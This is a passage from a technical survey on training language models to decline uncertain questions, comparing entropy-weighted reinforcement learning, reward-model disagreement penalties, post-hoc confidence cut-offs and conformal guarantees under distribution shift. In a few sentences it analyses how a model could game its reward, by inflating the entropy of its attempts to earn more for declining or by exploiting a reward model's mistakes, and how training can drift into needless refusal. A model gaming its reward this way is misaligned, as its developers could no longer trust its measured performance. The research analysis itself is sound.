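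reward if wrong = −β₁ − β₂ × (1/Hᵢ) / (mean of 1/H over the wrong responses)

Suppose β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5, and a group contains two right responses, with entropies of 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong responses with the same entropies.

| Entropy | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The method penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, as a calibration reward would. But it also rewards confident right answers less than hesitant ones, because it is meant to encourage exploration. The higher-entropy response earns more in both columns, so the reward counters overconfidence without making entropy a better guide to which answers are right. The paper's main comparison measures accuracy on mathematics problems.

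SEED-GRPO, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEED-GRPO*, uses the semantic entropy of the whole rollout group:

weighted advantage = advantage × f(α × SE / SE_max)

The function f shrinks the update when the answers disagree, on the theory that the reward is less reliable for questions beyond the model's current ability. By default f is linear and α is 0.02. If f(x) is 1 − x and the entropy stays below its stated maximum, no update shrinks by more than 2%. The main results are again accuracy scores, including 83.4% on MATH-500.

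Every response in a group gets the same weight, so SEED-GRPO doesn't favor confident answers over hesitant ones. If a developer combined it with a reward for declining, it would slow learning on the questions where the model most needs to learn to decline. In a group with seven different wrong answers and one "I don't know", semantic entropy is at its highest, so the update towards declining would be smaller. Strong enough down-weighting might help keep the model from always declining, but it would also delay appropriate refusals.

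ACE, from Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, comes closest to a calibration method. It leaves right answers alone and multiplies the negative advantage of each wrong answer by

1 + α log(1 + e^c), where c = log(probability under the current model / probability under the reference model)

With α = 1, the factor is 3.13 for c = 2, 1.69 for c = 0 and 1.05 for c = −3. "Overconfident" here means that a mistake has become more likely during training. If the model wrongly said "Sydney" 95% of the time before training and still does, c is 0 and the factor is 1.69. If the probability of a mistake rose from 1% to 7.4%, c is 2 and the factor is 3.13, even though the model rarely makes that mistake.

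In the experiments, the team divided c by the response's length in tokens. If a 500-token response has become 7.4 times as likely, c is 0.004 and the factor is 1.695, compared with 1.693 when c is 0. ACE may therefore work largely by raising the penalty for all mistakes. A variant that adds no penalty when c is 0 or below gives mixed evidence. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right was 91.3% with GRPO, 93.1% with the variant and 94.3% with ACE.

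Xu and colleagues found that, at every checkpoint, mistakes that had become more likely than under the reference model were less common with ACE and had gained less probability. Making a mistake more likely is a kind of overconfidence, but their main results don't include ECE or AUROC, or show whether a user could rely on the model's confidence to decide which answers to trust.

### What entropy leaves out

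In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed cosine dispersion, criticized the use of entropy as a weight. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, so a near miss counts the same as a completely different answer. It also ignores whether the rewards differ. Ten different wrong answers have the highest possible entropy but give GRPO no training signal, because every reward is 0. GRPO gets a strong signal from five right answers and five copies of one wrong answer, which have an entropy of 0.69 nats. A method that shrinks updates whenever entropy is high weakens this signal too.

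Their alternative, Geometric-aware Calibrated Policy Optimization (GCPO), multiplies the advantage by

(1 − α × CD²) × (1 + α × RD)

CD is the cosine dispersion of the answers. RD, or reward dispersion, is the total distance of the rewards from their mean, divided by the largest total possible. For ten answers scored 0 or 1, RD is 1 when five are right, 0.36 when one is right and 0 when none are. The strength α shrinks as the group gets larger. Another version replaces CD with "barycentric transport", which measures how far the center of each cluster lies from the average direction of all the answers.

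With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the new weights improved on entropy, but entropy had already provided most of the gain:

| Weight | NarrativeQA accuracy | HotpotQA word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 66.2% | 50.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 71.8% | 57.3 |
| GCPO, cosine dispersion | 72.6% | 60.0 |
| GCPO, barycentric transport | 73.8% | 60.8 |

The paper's "calibration gap" is a mismatch between entropy and the spread of rewards, not between confidence and accuracy. That matters for weighting learning, where the weight should reflect how informative a group is, but a signal for declining should reflect how likely the model is to be wrong. On MATH problems, semantic entropy had a rank correlation of −0.73 with the model's success rate, the same as barycentric transport and stronger than cosine dispersion's −0.66. On a harder set of olympiad problems, all three correlations were between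 −0.44 and −0.47. The critique therefore gives little reason to replace semantic entropy for deciding which questions to decline.

### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

Another use of uncertainty concerns the judges instead of the model that answers. A model trained against a reward model, as in UALIGN, may learn to exploit its mistakes. One possible safeguard is to train several reward models and penalize their disagreement:

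R = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

Here the variance is measured across reward models scoring the same answer. Suppose four reward models give a detailed answer scores of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.70 and the variance is 0.11, so subtracting λ = 2 times the variance leaves a reward of 0.48. If all four give "I don't know" a score of 0.50, declining earns more, even though the detailed answer has the higher average score. A vague answer that all four score at 0.50 would also earn more than the detailed one.

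A penalty on variance in scores across reward models can favor responses that are bland or decline to answer, if the models give those responses similar scores. But if the models were trained on few refusals, their scores for "I don't know" might differ more, and the penalty would then discourage declining.

Neither effect would make refusals calibrated, because disagreement between reward models doesn't measure whether the answering model can answer correctly. Reward models may give a correct answer on an unusual subject very different scores, or they may all score a popular misconception highly. A direct test would be to train the same model with λ at 0 and at several higher values, then compare coverage on questions it could and couldn't answer before this training. If coverage fell equally on both, the penalty would have made the model decline more often without making it better at choosing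 which questions to decline. The test should also count vague answers, since a model can become less informative without declining more often.

### Frozen and live signals

A reward can use a frozen estimate of the answering model's own uncertainty, measured in the original model. Like AWA-RL's success rates, this estimate goes out of date as training changes the model's answers. If a developer labels the Canberra question as one to decline because its entropy is 0.90 nats, the model is still rewarded for declining after it has learned to answer "Canberra" every time.

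A live estimate, computed from the current model, would fall to 0 in this case, but it would also fall to 0 if the model settled on "Sydney". The shortened programs in Jin and colleagues' experiment show that a live signal can rise without any matching improvement in the answers.

Jenane and colleagues avoid both problems by training the model to state its uncertainty while leaving its answers unchanged, so their frozen targets stay current. This doesn't work if training is also meant to improve the answers. A developer can then recompute the estimates periodically and use graded questions kept out of training to check whether the signal still separates right answers from wrong ones.

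### Token probabilities after reasoning training

Training a model to reason can also change what its token probabilities measure. Answer-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, which Damani and colleagues attribute to the model usually settling on an answer while it reasons. This inflates the probability of the tokens that follow. For example, if six of ten chains of reasoning end in "Canberra", three in "Sydney" and one in "Melbourne", the model may then write each city with nearly 100% probability. Token entropy at the answer would be close to 0 in all ten responses, even though the semantic entropy across them is 0.90 nats.

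Token probabilities are also more useful at some points in a response than at others. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways: by imitating a stronger model's correct solutions, by reinforcement learning with the correctness reward, and by distillation, which trains Qwen to match the stronger model's token probabilities on Qwen's own responses.

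They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. They used this confidence before any reasoning to predict whether the model's most common answer would be right. After reasoning, they averaged it over each response and held a vote among the most confident 10% of responses to each problem. The table gives averages over four sets of problems.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all responses | Accuracy, vote of most confident 10% |
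|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems it went on to get wrong. Its AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.320, which is further from chance (0.5), so confidence still carries information, but in reverse. If a developer chose before training to decline the lowest-confidence problems and didn't recheck that rule afterward, the model would mostly decline problems it could solve, which is worse than declining at random.

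Confidence over finished responses changed in the opposite way. Using it to choose among answers helped after reinforcement learning but lowered accuracy after the other two kinds of training. Li and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning model's confidence was uninformative at first and became reliable only after the model had committed to a line of reasoning. After distillation, early confidence was useful, but later in the response wrong answers could have higher confidence than right ones. The vote compares different answers to the same problem, though, so these results don't show whether finished-response confidence would identify which problems to decline.

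These findings complicate basing the reward for declining on token entropy, for example by making "I don't know" worth more when the model's attempts have high entropy. Entropy at the answer is close to 0 once the reasoning has reached an answer, and entropy averaged over the whole response depends on the response's wording and length. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MATH problems, entropy without clustering by meaning had a rank correlation of only −0.32 with success, compared with −0.73 for semantic entropy.

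A live version could also let the model exploit the reward by spreading its probability over more possible wordings in its attempts, which would raise their entropy and increase the reward for declining. Rewarding low entropy in every response wouldn't solve this, because "I don't know" is a short, fixed phrase that a model can learn to write with almost no entropy. RENT, Intuitor, GTPO, SEED-GRPO, ACE and GCPO don't reward declining separately, so their gains in accuracy don't show how such a reward would work.

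## Training refusal into the model compared with a threshold applied afterwards

A developer can let the model answer every question, as with RLCR, and use software to withhold any answer whose confidence score is below a cut-off. The model itself needs no special training for this, because the score can come from semantic entropy, a probe's output, or P(True). P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when a second prompt asks whether its answer is true.

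### The case for each approach

The main advantage of a cut-off is that a developer can change it at any time, unlike the threshold set by a ternary reward. A cut-off also leaves the model's answers unchanged, so setting it to zero restores them all.

The computation and graded data that a threshold needs depend on the uncertainty score. Semantic entropy requires generating about ten extra answers per question. A probe adds almost no computation but must be trained on graded answers, and P(True) needs them for rescaling. Moon measured how many graded answers P(True) needs on OLMo 3 7B, using a threshold of 75% and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −3 for a wrong one. Raw P(True) averaged −0.89 points per question, far below the 0 from declining every question. Rescaling it with 100 graded questions raised the average to −0.04, with 200 to +0.02, and with 2,540 to +0.04.

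How well a threshold works also depends on the score it is applied to. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a 2026 paper on training models to judge their own solutions, raising the threshold improved the accuracy of the remaining answers only marginally before that training, but clearly after it.

A model trained to decline needs only one response and no second step at run time, and it can stop reasoning once it decides to decline. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that a stated confidence still needs an outside rule to turn it into a decision, so it trains a model to follow a confidence target in its prompt instead. Training can also change how the model attempts a problem, which matters when a mistake along the way can't be undone.

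### Better answers or better refusals

A fair comparison requires equal coverage. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right isn't necessarily better at declining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, because the second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore counted how many questions a trained model answered, then set the cut-off so that the threshold method answered the same number.

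They split any remaining difference into two parts. Suppose the original model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. A cut-off withholds 40 answers, 32 of them wrong, which leaves 18 errors among 60 answers, or 30%. A trained model also declines 40 questions, including 32 that the original model got wrong, but training has corrected three of its other answers. It makes 15 errors, or 25%, although its refusals are no better chosen. In general,

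error rate among answers = e/k − A − D(1 − k)/k

where e is the original model's error rate, k is coverage, A is the net number of corrected answers as a share of those given, and D is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong.

The experiments covered three models and three sets of factual questions. With a ternary reward of 1, 0 and −1, D averaged 84.3%. A cut-off on the original model reached 84.6% with semantic entropy, 74.8% with P(True) and 59.5% with the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Training therefore chose refusals better than a cut-off on P(True) or log probability, but no better than one on semantic entropy. Its remaining advantage was in A, which averaged 5.1% with training and is zero by definition for a cut-off, since the answers don't change.

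This suggests training the model only to answer correctly, then applying a cut-off. The table shows average error rates when coverage matches that of the model trained with the ternary reward.

| Method | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|
| Ternary reward | 26.9% |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 31.3% |
| Original model, probe | 31.5% |
| Accuracy training, semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Accuracy training, probe | 26.0% |

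All the trained models started from the same checkpoints and used the same questions. Averaged over the three models and three settings of the reward for declining, accuracy training with a probe had an error rate 1.5 points lower than the ternary reward. Its error rate was 5.1 points lower on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but 0.3 points higher on the other two models.

Applying a cut-off after training controlled coverage much better than changing the reward for declining. Raising that reward from −0.5 to 0.5, which in theory raises the confidence needed to answer from 25% to 75%, changed coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases. In a separate test, raising it from −1 to −0.9 caused an abrupt drop in coverage, and further increases had little effect. GRPO would produce such a jump because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reward's size in groups without a right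 answer.

Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted them after training.

### Policy learning against answer selection

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) compares training refusal into Qwen3-14B with applying a threshold afterwards. For a threshold τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0. Reinforcement learning used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and the tests used 65% and 85%.

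For policy learning, they trained four variants of the model to write either an answer or "IDK". For answer selection, the original model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each. They then added weights to the same model and trained those weights to judge whether an answer to a given question was right. Platt scaling on 500 other questions turned this selector's scores into probabilities. The table gives results on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, averaged over both thresholds.

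| Method | Answered | Wrong among answers given | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Original model, rescaled P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

The selector beat rescaled P(True) by 0.018 points per question, with a 99% interval of 0.010 to 0.026. Rescaling P(True) with the selector's training labels gave no improvement, so the gain required learning a new score.

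Raising the threshold τ from 65% to 85% cut the selector's coverage from about 41% to 21%, while coverage for the best reinforcement learning variant fell by only 2 points. One reason for the smaller drop may be that τ often cancels out of the training signal. If three of eight responses are right and five are wrong, each right answer earns a reward 5/7 higher than the average of the other seven, whether τ is 60% or 90%. The threshold affects the update only when a group of responses contains both answers and abstentions.

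The selector used more data but less computation than the reinforcement learning variants. Each reinforcement learning run used 504 questions and took about two hours. Each selector run used all 2,000 questions and took under 40 minutes, plus about 1.8 hours to prepare answers that the selection methods shared. The differences among the reinforcement learning variants changed direction between random seeds, and the planned statistical tests didn't compare those variants directly with the selector.

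Terven and colleagues conclude that learning which answers to show was effective in this setting, and that their results don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning. On NQ-Open, a question set not used in training, every method scored lower than declining every question would have.

Moon compared the two methods on more equal data, using the same graded questions to rescale P(True) and to fine-tune OLMo 3 7B. At a threshold of 75%, the cut-off on rescaled P(True) scored +0.036 and the fine-tuned model scored +0.004. At 90%, the cut-off scored slightly below declining every question. Fine-tuning worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised the score at 75% from −0.054 to +0.088 in a single run.

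### Where training has won

Mohamadi and colleagues compared their ternary-reward models with an RLCR-style model that declined when its stated confidence fell below a cut-off. On the hardest levels of MATH, the two approaches performed equally well when errors carried no penalty. The ternary reward did better at every other penalty, especially high ones, but it required training a separate model for each penalty, while the cut-off approach used one model for all of them.

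Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained one model for five levels of caution. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the level. A sentence in the prompt signals the level. At the lowest, it instructs the model always to attempt an answer, and at the highest it reads "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

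Maximizing the average of these rewards can lead to constant abstention, so their method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity for each question:

(1 − r) log P(right) + r log(1 − P(wrong))

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, which preserves a push towards answering even when the model nearly always declines. To see what this objective favors, suppose attempts at a question are right with probability p. The objective is highest when the model always attempts the question if p is at least r, and otherwise attempts it with probability

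(1 − r) / (1 − p)

With r = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the best attempt rate under the new objective is 40%, although the average reward would be highest with no attempts. The new objective keeps the model practising on questions below the threshold, which leads to some errors.

In training, each response gets a weight based on the results of its group:

weight if right = (1 − r) / (R + ε) + r / (R + I + ε)

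weight if declined = r / (R + I + ε)

Here R and I are the numbers of right answers and abstentions, and ε, set to 1 for the mathematics experiments, keeps rare outcomes from getting extreme weights. Wrong answers get 0, and the algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. In a group with one right answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers, with r = 0.4, the right answer ends up with 0.303 and each abstention with 0.003. The plain rewards would give 0.725 and 0.125 after the same subtraction, a much stronger relative incentive to decline. In a group without a right answer, abstentions still score above wrong answers, so the model also learns to decline.

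Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained with GracefulRL on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared with models that used RLCR and a threshold applied afterwards. GracefulRL solved more problems at each error rate across the four test sets combined. On AIME problems, switching the 4B model from the boldest prompt to the most cautious one reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, and reduced right answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

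These levels of caution aren't exact thresholds. At most 20.9% of the AIME responses, counting refusals, can have been right at r = 0, and so at most 17.8% at r = 0.8. This means no more than two thirds of the answers given at r = 0.8 were right, although answering raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

GracefulRL and RLCR used the same problems, number of responses per update, learning rate and number of training steps. But GracefulRL also changed how the algorithm computes updates, which can affect problem-solving as well as refusals. RLCR's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell as its calibration improved. On the smaller model, RLCR stated only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the cut-off could make only coarse distinctions between answers. The result shows that GracefulRL beat this version of RLCR, but not that it would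 beat accuracy training followed by a good probe.

Arora and colleagues' Minesweeper experiment gives a stronger argument for training. Their model opened squares on a grid with hidden mines. Opening a mine counted as an error, and running out of turns without hitting one counted as declining. With r = 0, the model solved 67.4% of boards and hit a mine or made an invalid move on 17.0%. With r = 0.5, it solved 77.4% and made such errors on 6.0%. The gain wasn't steady, since at r = 0.25 the model solved only 66.0%. A threshold applied to the final result can't undo a move that has already hit a mine. A developer could apply a threshold to each move instead, but the experiment didn't include this.

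### Stopping partway through the reasoning

A threshold method can also save computation by stopping early. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, leave the model unchanged and estimate after every token how likely its final answer is to be right. If x is the question and y₁…yₜ is the response so far, the rule is to stop and decline when

V(x, y₁…yₜ) < r

where V is the expected reward for continuing and r is the reward for stopping. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, V is the chance that the final answer will be right. If r is 0.3 and that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2, stopping earns 0.1 more on average than finishing.

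They prove that, if V is known exactly, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing. The rule can still stop too soon. Suppose the next step has a 0.35 probability of raising the chance of success to 80% and otherwise reduces it to zero. V is 0.28, so the rule stops and earns 0.3. Taking one more step and then deciding would earn 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.3, or about 0.48, on average.

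A small probe estimates V from the model's internal activity. The probe is trained on complete solutions marked right or wrong, and every position in a solution gets the same mark. The table shows each method's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when it declined 90% of the problems.

| Model | Accuracy without declining | Best method with one fixed decision point | Stopping at any token |
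|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The fixed methods decided whether to decline either before the response or after its first 100 tokens. Deciding before the response saves the most computation per refusal. The dynamic rule saved 63–86% as many tokens as deciding before the response when both methods declined 10% of problems, and 92–95% as many when both declined 90%.

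Davidov and colleagues' main comparison did not include a threshold applied to finished answers, which would use more computation but could take the whole solution into account. The results therefore show that continued checking during the response helps, but not how much accuracy is lost by stopping early. They also weaken one argument for training refusals, because early stopping worked without retraining the model.

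### Why the comparisons disagree

Thresholds have done best on short factual questions, with a probe, a learned selector or rescaled P(True) as the score. Training has done best on mathematics, where it was compared with a threshold on the model's written confidence, and in a game where mistakes are final. Because the subject and the kind of score changed together, these results can't show whether mathematics itself favors training. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems with the same update method, teaching one when to decline and the other only to solve them. The second would then get a probe, and the two would be compared at equal coverage.

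Developers can also combine the approaches. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a Qwen3-8B model trained with the ternary reward. At low coverage, this model matched and sometimes beat an accuracy-trained model with a probe on two of three question sets. On those two sets, the accuracy-trained model did better near the coverage that the ternary-reward model had without a probe. Adding a probe can only reduce the number of answers, because it can't recover one that the model never gave.

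## Why calibrated refusal can fail on unfamiliar questions

Developers can train a model to refuse or apply a cut-off afterwards. Both methods rely on a link between the model's accuracy and a signal such as entropy or stated confidence. Developers establish that link on one set of questions, and it may not hold on another. Calibration therefore depends on the questions as well as the model.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD and tested it on SQuAD and five other datasets. When the model gave its answer a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. If half the questions at that confidence came from SQuAD and half from the other datasets, 62.5% of the answers would be right. The model would look well calibrated on the mixture, although it was underconfident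 on SQuAD and overconfident on the other datasets.

### Four ways the questions can change

A refusal policy can stay accurate on harder questions if its uncertainty signal changes with the difficulty. Suppose a model's low-entropy answers are right 90% of the time and its high-entropy answers 30%. If half of its answers have low entropy, its overall accuracy is 60%. On a harder set where only a fifth do, overall accuracy is 42%, but a policy of answering only at low entropy is still right 90% of the time, though it answers fewer questions. The policy becomes less reliable when accuracy falls but the signal barely changes, a pattern Wang and colleagues found with stated confidence on harder problems.

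On a new subject, agreement among a model's samples can stop being a reliable sign that an answer is correct, even if the questions are no harder on average. If the model's training text repeats many myths about the subject, its samples will agree on wrong answers more often than they did on earlier subjects.

A new answer format or language can change the uncertainty signal. The entropy of a choice among four options can't exceed 1.39 nats, but with 77 options it can reach 4.34, so a cut-off chosen for one format may make no sense for the other. Accuracy can change too. In *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a small model sorted bank customers' messages by purpose. It was right 81.2% of the time when choosing among five purposes and 18.6% when choosing among 77.

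Unfamiliar questions may also give a model a new reason to decline, such as a false premise. A model asked when Australia moved its capital from Sydney to Canberra might give the same year every time, although Sydney was never the national capital. Kamath and colleagues tried using low confidence to detect questions that the accompanying passage didn't answer. With the best threshold, the model's own probability gave the right result on 53.1% of questions, compared with 54.0% for a classifier trained to predict the model's errors and 48.9% for a rule that treated every question alike.

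### When a trained policy keeps answering

Suppose developers train a model with a penalty of λ = 3, so a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. The answering threshold is 75%. On the training questions, low-entropy answers are right 90% of the time, so answering earns on average

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

The model learns to answer whenever its entropy is low. Users then ask it about a new field full of common misconceptions, where its low-entropy answers are right only 60% of the time. The entropy is as low as before, so the model still answers, and its average reward becomes

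0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

Declining would have earned a reward of 0. Sampling more answers wouldn't help, because they would repeat the same misconceptions. The developers couldn't detect the problem from coverage either, since the model answers low-entropy questions as often as it did in training. They would need graded questions from the new field.

The same fall in accuracy matters less when the penalty for errors is small. With λ = 1, answering in the new field still yields an average reward of 0.2, so the policy remains the right one. Declining becomes better once λ exceeds 1.5.

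If half of the low-entropy questions come from each field, 75% of the answers are right and the average reward is 0, the same as for declining them all. Recalibrating on this mixture would assign 75% confidence to every answer, which is correct on average but too low for the familiar field and too high for the unfamiliar one. To keep the reward of 0.6 on familiar questions and avoid the loss on unfamiliar ones, the model needs a signal that distinguishes the two fields.

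### Early evidence

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths. As the distortion increased, accuracy and calibration worsened for every method. Temperature scaling, one of the methods, divides a model's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out examples. It worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose significantly as the distortion grew. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five models gave most of the benefit.

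In one text experiment, researchers trained a small network to sort posts into ten discussion groups, then gave it posts from ten other groups, so every answer was wrong. An entropy threshold can withhold these answers only if entropy is higher on the unfamiliar posts than on familiar ones, and only ensembles consistently met this condition.

Kamath and colleagues directly studied the decision to decline. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from a dataset the developer was assumed not to have seen. They trained a simple classifier to predict the model's errors from its five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. They trained one version only on SQuAD and another on SQuAD plus a third dataset. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80% of the answers right.

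| Confidence signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Variance over 30 dropout passes | 24.5% |
| Average probability over 30 dropout passes | 57.5% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD | 53.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and a third set | 56.1% |
| The same classifier with dropout signals | 60.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

Variance probably did badly because the passes can all give the same middling probability, as when ten versions of a model each give Canberra 60%. The classifier's advantage nearly disappeared when all the test questions came from SQuAD or all from another set. The model's probabilities were therefore about as useful as the classifier within each set, and the main difficulty was applying one threshold to both.

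The third set helped most when it resembled the unseen one. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use passages from the web, each helped with the other, while no set helped much with HotpotQA's multi-step questions. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from strict grading. For one pair of sets, Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident answers that had been marked wrong and judged 62 acceptable.

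Larger models have the same problem. Terven and colleagues calibrated their learned selector on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open. At a threshold of 85%, the share of shown answers that were wrong rose from 11.3% on TriviaQA to 33.8% on NQ-Open. The selector's AUROC fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.79. Grading accounts for part of the gap here too, since a partial human review found 19 correct answers on NQ-Open that exact matching had marked wrong. After those grades were corrected, the selector's average score on NQ-Open was −0.004, which is indistinguishable from the zero it would get by declining every question.

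### What conformal abstention guarantees

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied one to agreement among sampled answers in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. The method samples several answers to a question from the model and picks the one that the most other samples match. It shows this answer if at least m samples match it and declines otherwise.

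To choose m, the developer needs n graded questions and a limit α on errors. Let W(m) be the number of graded questions that the method would answer wrongly at cut-off m. The method uses the smallest m for which

(W(m) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 graded questions and a limit of 10%, the model can answer at most nine of them wrongly. Its chance of answering a new question wrongly is then at most 10%, averaged over the possible sets of graded questions.

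To see why, we can add the new question to the 99 graded ones and find the most lenient cut-off that allows at most ten errors among all 100. The chosen cut-off is at least as strict, because the 1 in the formula already represents an error on the new question. If each of the 100 questions was equally likely to be the new one, the new question has at most a 10% chance of being among those ten or fewer errors.

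That last step requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one pool meet this condition, but questions from a new field don't, because the model is more likely to get them wrong. Suppose every question has low entropy, as in the example above, and a developer uses the familiar field to set a 12% error limit. The method could answer every question, since only 10% of the answers in that field are wrong. In the new field, it would then answer 40% of questions wrongly.

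Exchangeability can fail even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studies cases where the way a model runs changes after calibration. For example, lowering the sampling temperature would let more answers past the old cut-off.

The guarantee also applies only to the chance of answering and being wrong, so a model that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong still meets a 10% limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) aims instead to limit the error rate among the answers given.

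*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that meeting the limit can also require declining many questions. If a model would get 40% of questions wrong and the limit is 10%, it must decline at least 30% of them, and 30% is enough only if it would have gotten every declined question wrong. Agreement between samples can't identify those questions when the model repeats its mistakes. If all the samples agree on a wrong answer for more than 10% of questions, a cut-off based on agreement can meet the limit only by declining every question.

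### Certified thresholds on shifted questions

Saeed and colleagues tested whether certified thresholds survive several kinds of shift. Their models choose from a list of options, and a simple classifier estimates the risk of an error from signals such as the entropy, the gap between the two most probable options and the number of options. They set the cut-off with a procedure called Learn-then-Test:

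1. Fit the risk score and propose cut-offs using half of the graded questions.
2. Test the cut-offs on the other half, strictest first. A cut-off passes if an upper confidence bound on its error rate is below the limit.
3. Stop at the first failure and use the last cut-off that passed.

This keeps the error rate among answers within the limit with at least 90% probability, but only if the graded and new questions are exchangeable. The full SHIFT-JEV system also measures how far each input is from familiar ones and can apply a stricter cut-off to distant inputs.

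No guarantee covers an unseen distribution shift, so the researchers counted how often each rule exceeded a 10% limit. They tested each rule 27 times per model, using nine shifted test sets for each of three training runs.

| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B: violations / coverage | Qwen3-4B: violations / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified cut-off | 15 / 43.4% | 5 / 55.5% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 / 53.6% | 9 / 73.8% |
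| Learned uncertainty score, certified cut-off | 5 / 37.9% | 3 / 55.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4 / 33.3% | 6 / 60.1% |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter cut-off for every input | 3 / 32.8% | 2 / 52.7% |

Conformal prediction sets did badly partly because they offer a different guarantee, that the right option is usually in a set of plausible ones. The rule in the last row uses the stricter of two cut-offs, one certified on familiar questions and the other on two other question sets. It had the fewest violations, but Saeed and colleagues found it only when analyzing their results, so it needs a fresh test.

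With a 5% error limit, SHIFT-JEV had no violations on either model, but it answered only 0.0% of the shifted questions on one and 1.4% on the other. The graded questions were too few to certify such a low error rate unless almost every answer was right.

Distance from familiar inputs predicted errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.50 on the larger. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and the models confidently gave wrong answers to some questions that resembled familiar ones. On the two hardest sets, 30–60% of even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong, so no confidence cut-off could have let it answer many questions safely.

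When the researchers removed the right option from the list, the system declined only about 40% of the questions on average. For the larger model, the share varied from 14% to 72% between training runs.

### Calibrating without graded answers

A new field may have few graded questions, but it often has many ungraded ones. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, sample two answers to each ungraded question and record only whether they agree. One pair of answers is weak evidence about a single question, but if the pairs agree on 70% of the questions with similar confidence scores, 70% is a good estimate of the average agreement at that score. The method fits a rising step function from score to agreement, so the model needs to give only one answer to each new question.

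The score can be the model's average token probability or the output of a small classifier trained on its internal activity to predict agreement. The table shows calibration error measured against correctness. "Matched" means the calibration and test questions came from the same set.

| Confidence | Mathematics: matched / new set | Question answering: matched / new set | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
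| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.102 / 0.101 | 0.293 / 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Token probability, corrected | 0.045 / 0.140 | 0.094 / 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Learned score, corrected | 0.046 / 0.095 | 0.119 / 0.157 | 0.076 |

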